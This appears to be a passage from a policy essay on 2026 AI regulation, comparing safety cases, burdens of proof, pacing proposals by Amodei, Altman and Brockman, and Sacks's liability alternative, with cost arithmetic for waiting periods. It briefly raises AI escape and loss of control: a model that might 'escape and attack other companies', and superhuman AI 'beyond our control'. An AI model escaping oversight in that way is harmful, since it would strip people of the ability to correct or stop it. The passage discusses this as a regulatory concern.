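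The other half of the evidence dilemma in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the risk of waiting for an accident. AI systems change faster than researchers can study them. With systems more capable than those of 2026, the first conclusive evidence of danger might be a catastrophe, and by then a precaution would be useless. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that concrete evidence may come too late but do not think this justifies acting on invented probabilities.

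Delay can also harm people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as he expects, some people will die because a model arrived late. These people are difficult to identify, so officials may give them too little weight. A bad early rule can also stay in force after the reasons for it no longer apply, as the computing thresholds in the state laws might.

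Critics of a reversed burden of proof also object that proof of safety may be unattainable. Safety cases partly avoid this problem because they cover a limited use and only have to show that a system is safe enough. A developer might well persuade a regulator that a model for reading X-rays, on a hospital computer with no internet connection, will not escape and attack other companies. It is much harder to make that case for a general agent with access to thousands of computers.

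A convincing safety case may be impossible for a system far more capable than its reviewers. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have warned that AI vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control", even if it is perfectly aligned. A regulator would then have to either refuse permission indefinitely or accept a weak case, as happened with the Nimrod.

Supporters can answer that if nobody can explain why a system is safe, nobody should build it. Scientists took that position on mirror bacteria, but they had little to lose by it. The argument is strong when the possible harm is irreversible and much weaker when courts could compensate the victims. A sensible regulator would therefore demand more evidence for the most capable systems than for ordinary ones, and would have to decide which systems belong in each group.

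### The pacing proposals of 2026

Employees at the leading AI companies made a much milder request on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. They did not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, so their request puts no burden of proof on developers.

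The signatories argued that no company or country can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by carrying on, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. A rule that binds every developer removes that difficulty. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lead legislators behind three state AI laws said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, so they evidently did not think their own laws were enough.

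On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation. He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh describe the details:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
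- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was "unacceptable".
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A significantly more capable model could not help to build its successors until a waiting period had passed.
- Capability thresholds would block models whose safety and security had not improved to match their abilities.

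The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing the next limit (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had argued in September for product liability instead of an approval regime (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

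| Proposal | Who has to show what | If the evidence is insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| July letter | Nobody has to show anything | Development continues |
| Amodei's risk assessments | The developer must describe the risk, but need not show that it is low | Development continues |
| Amodei's power to block | The government must find an unacceptable risk | Development continues |
| Amodei's waiting period | Nobody has to show anything | The developer waits, then continues |
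| Amodei's pacing thresholds | Probably the developer, that safety has kept up | The model stays blocked |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | The developer, that its safeguards work | The developer stays below the limit |
| Sacks's product liability | The victim, that a defect caused the injury | The victim gets nothing |

Amodei's plan therefore mixes several burdens of proof. Officials could use its blocking power more easily than the one in Anthropic's October draft, because they would not have to show that a catastrophe was imminent. But Amodei does not define "unacceptable", and he wants a formal procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Only the pacing thresholds come close to a safety case. Even there, it would depend on the details whether the developer has to prove that safety has kept up or the government has to prove that it hasn't.

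The waiting period is unusual because it needs neither a probability nor an argument. Amodei has suggested 60 to 90 days. Suppose that each day's delay of the next model costs society 100 million dollars. A 90-day wait costs 9 billion, so against a 10-trillion-dollar loss it is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by more than:

9 billion ÷ 10 trillion = 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100.

The waiting period helps only if people use the time to find and fix problems. When it ends, the developer may proceed even if nobody has learned anything. Someone also has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, and a developer in a hurry would prefer to call its new model a small improvement.

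Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which in the same example is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by about 1 in 7,000. It will still use new models for safety and security work during that time. It has also delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January. Parekh notes that Amodei describes such steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

### Who would benefit from the rules

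Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would get rules that protect them from competition. He wrote that testing and paperwork are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. Fixed costs do burden small companies more. A $20 million safety case would take 0.04 percent of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion a year, and 40 percent at one that earns $50 million.

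However, Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small firms would pay nothing to comply. VandeHei and Allen mention the opposite concern, that people can download smaller models and remove their safeguards. Exempting small developers weakens the charge of regulatory capture but leaves those smaller models outside the rules.

Critics on the left also distrust the companies' motives, but they want stronger public control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei first called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's share price rose about 8 percent on the morning Amodei published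 his plan. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the plan to ruin the company, but it is weak evidence of regulatory capture because share prices move for many reasons.

Amodei agrees that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep developers liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they have obeyed every rule. Both positions are hard to explain as attempts to protect Anthropic from competition or lawsuits, although the company's October draft would have overridden some state laws.

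Regulatory capture is a more serious danger once a law depends on safety cases, because a regulator without its own experts would have to rely on developers to explain their own arguments. Many British inspectors are engineers, so they can challenge an operator's engineers. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the United States needs "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". The government would have to compete for those experts with the companies whose safety cases they would judge.
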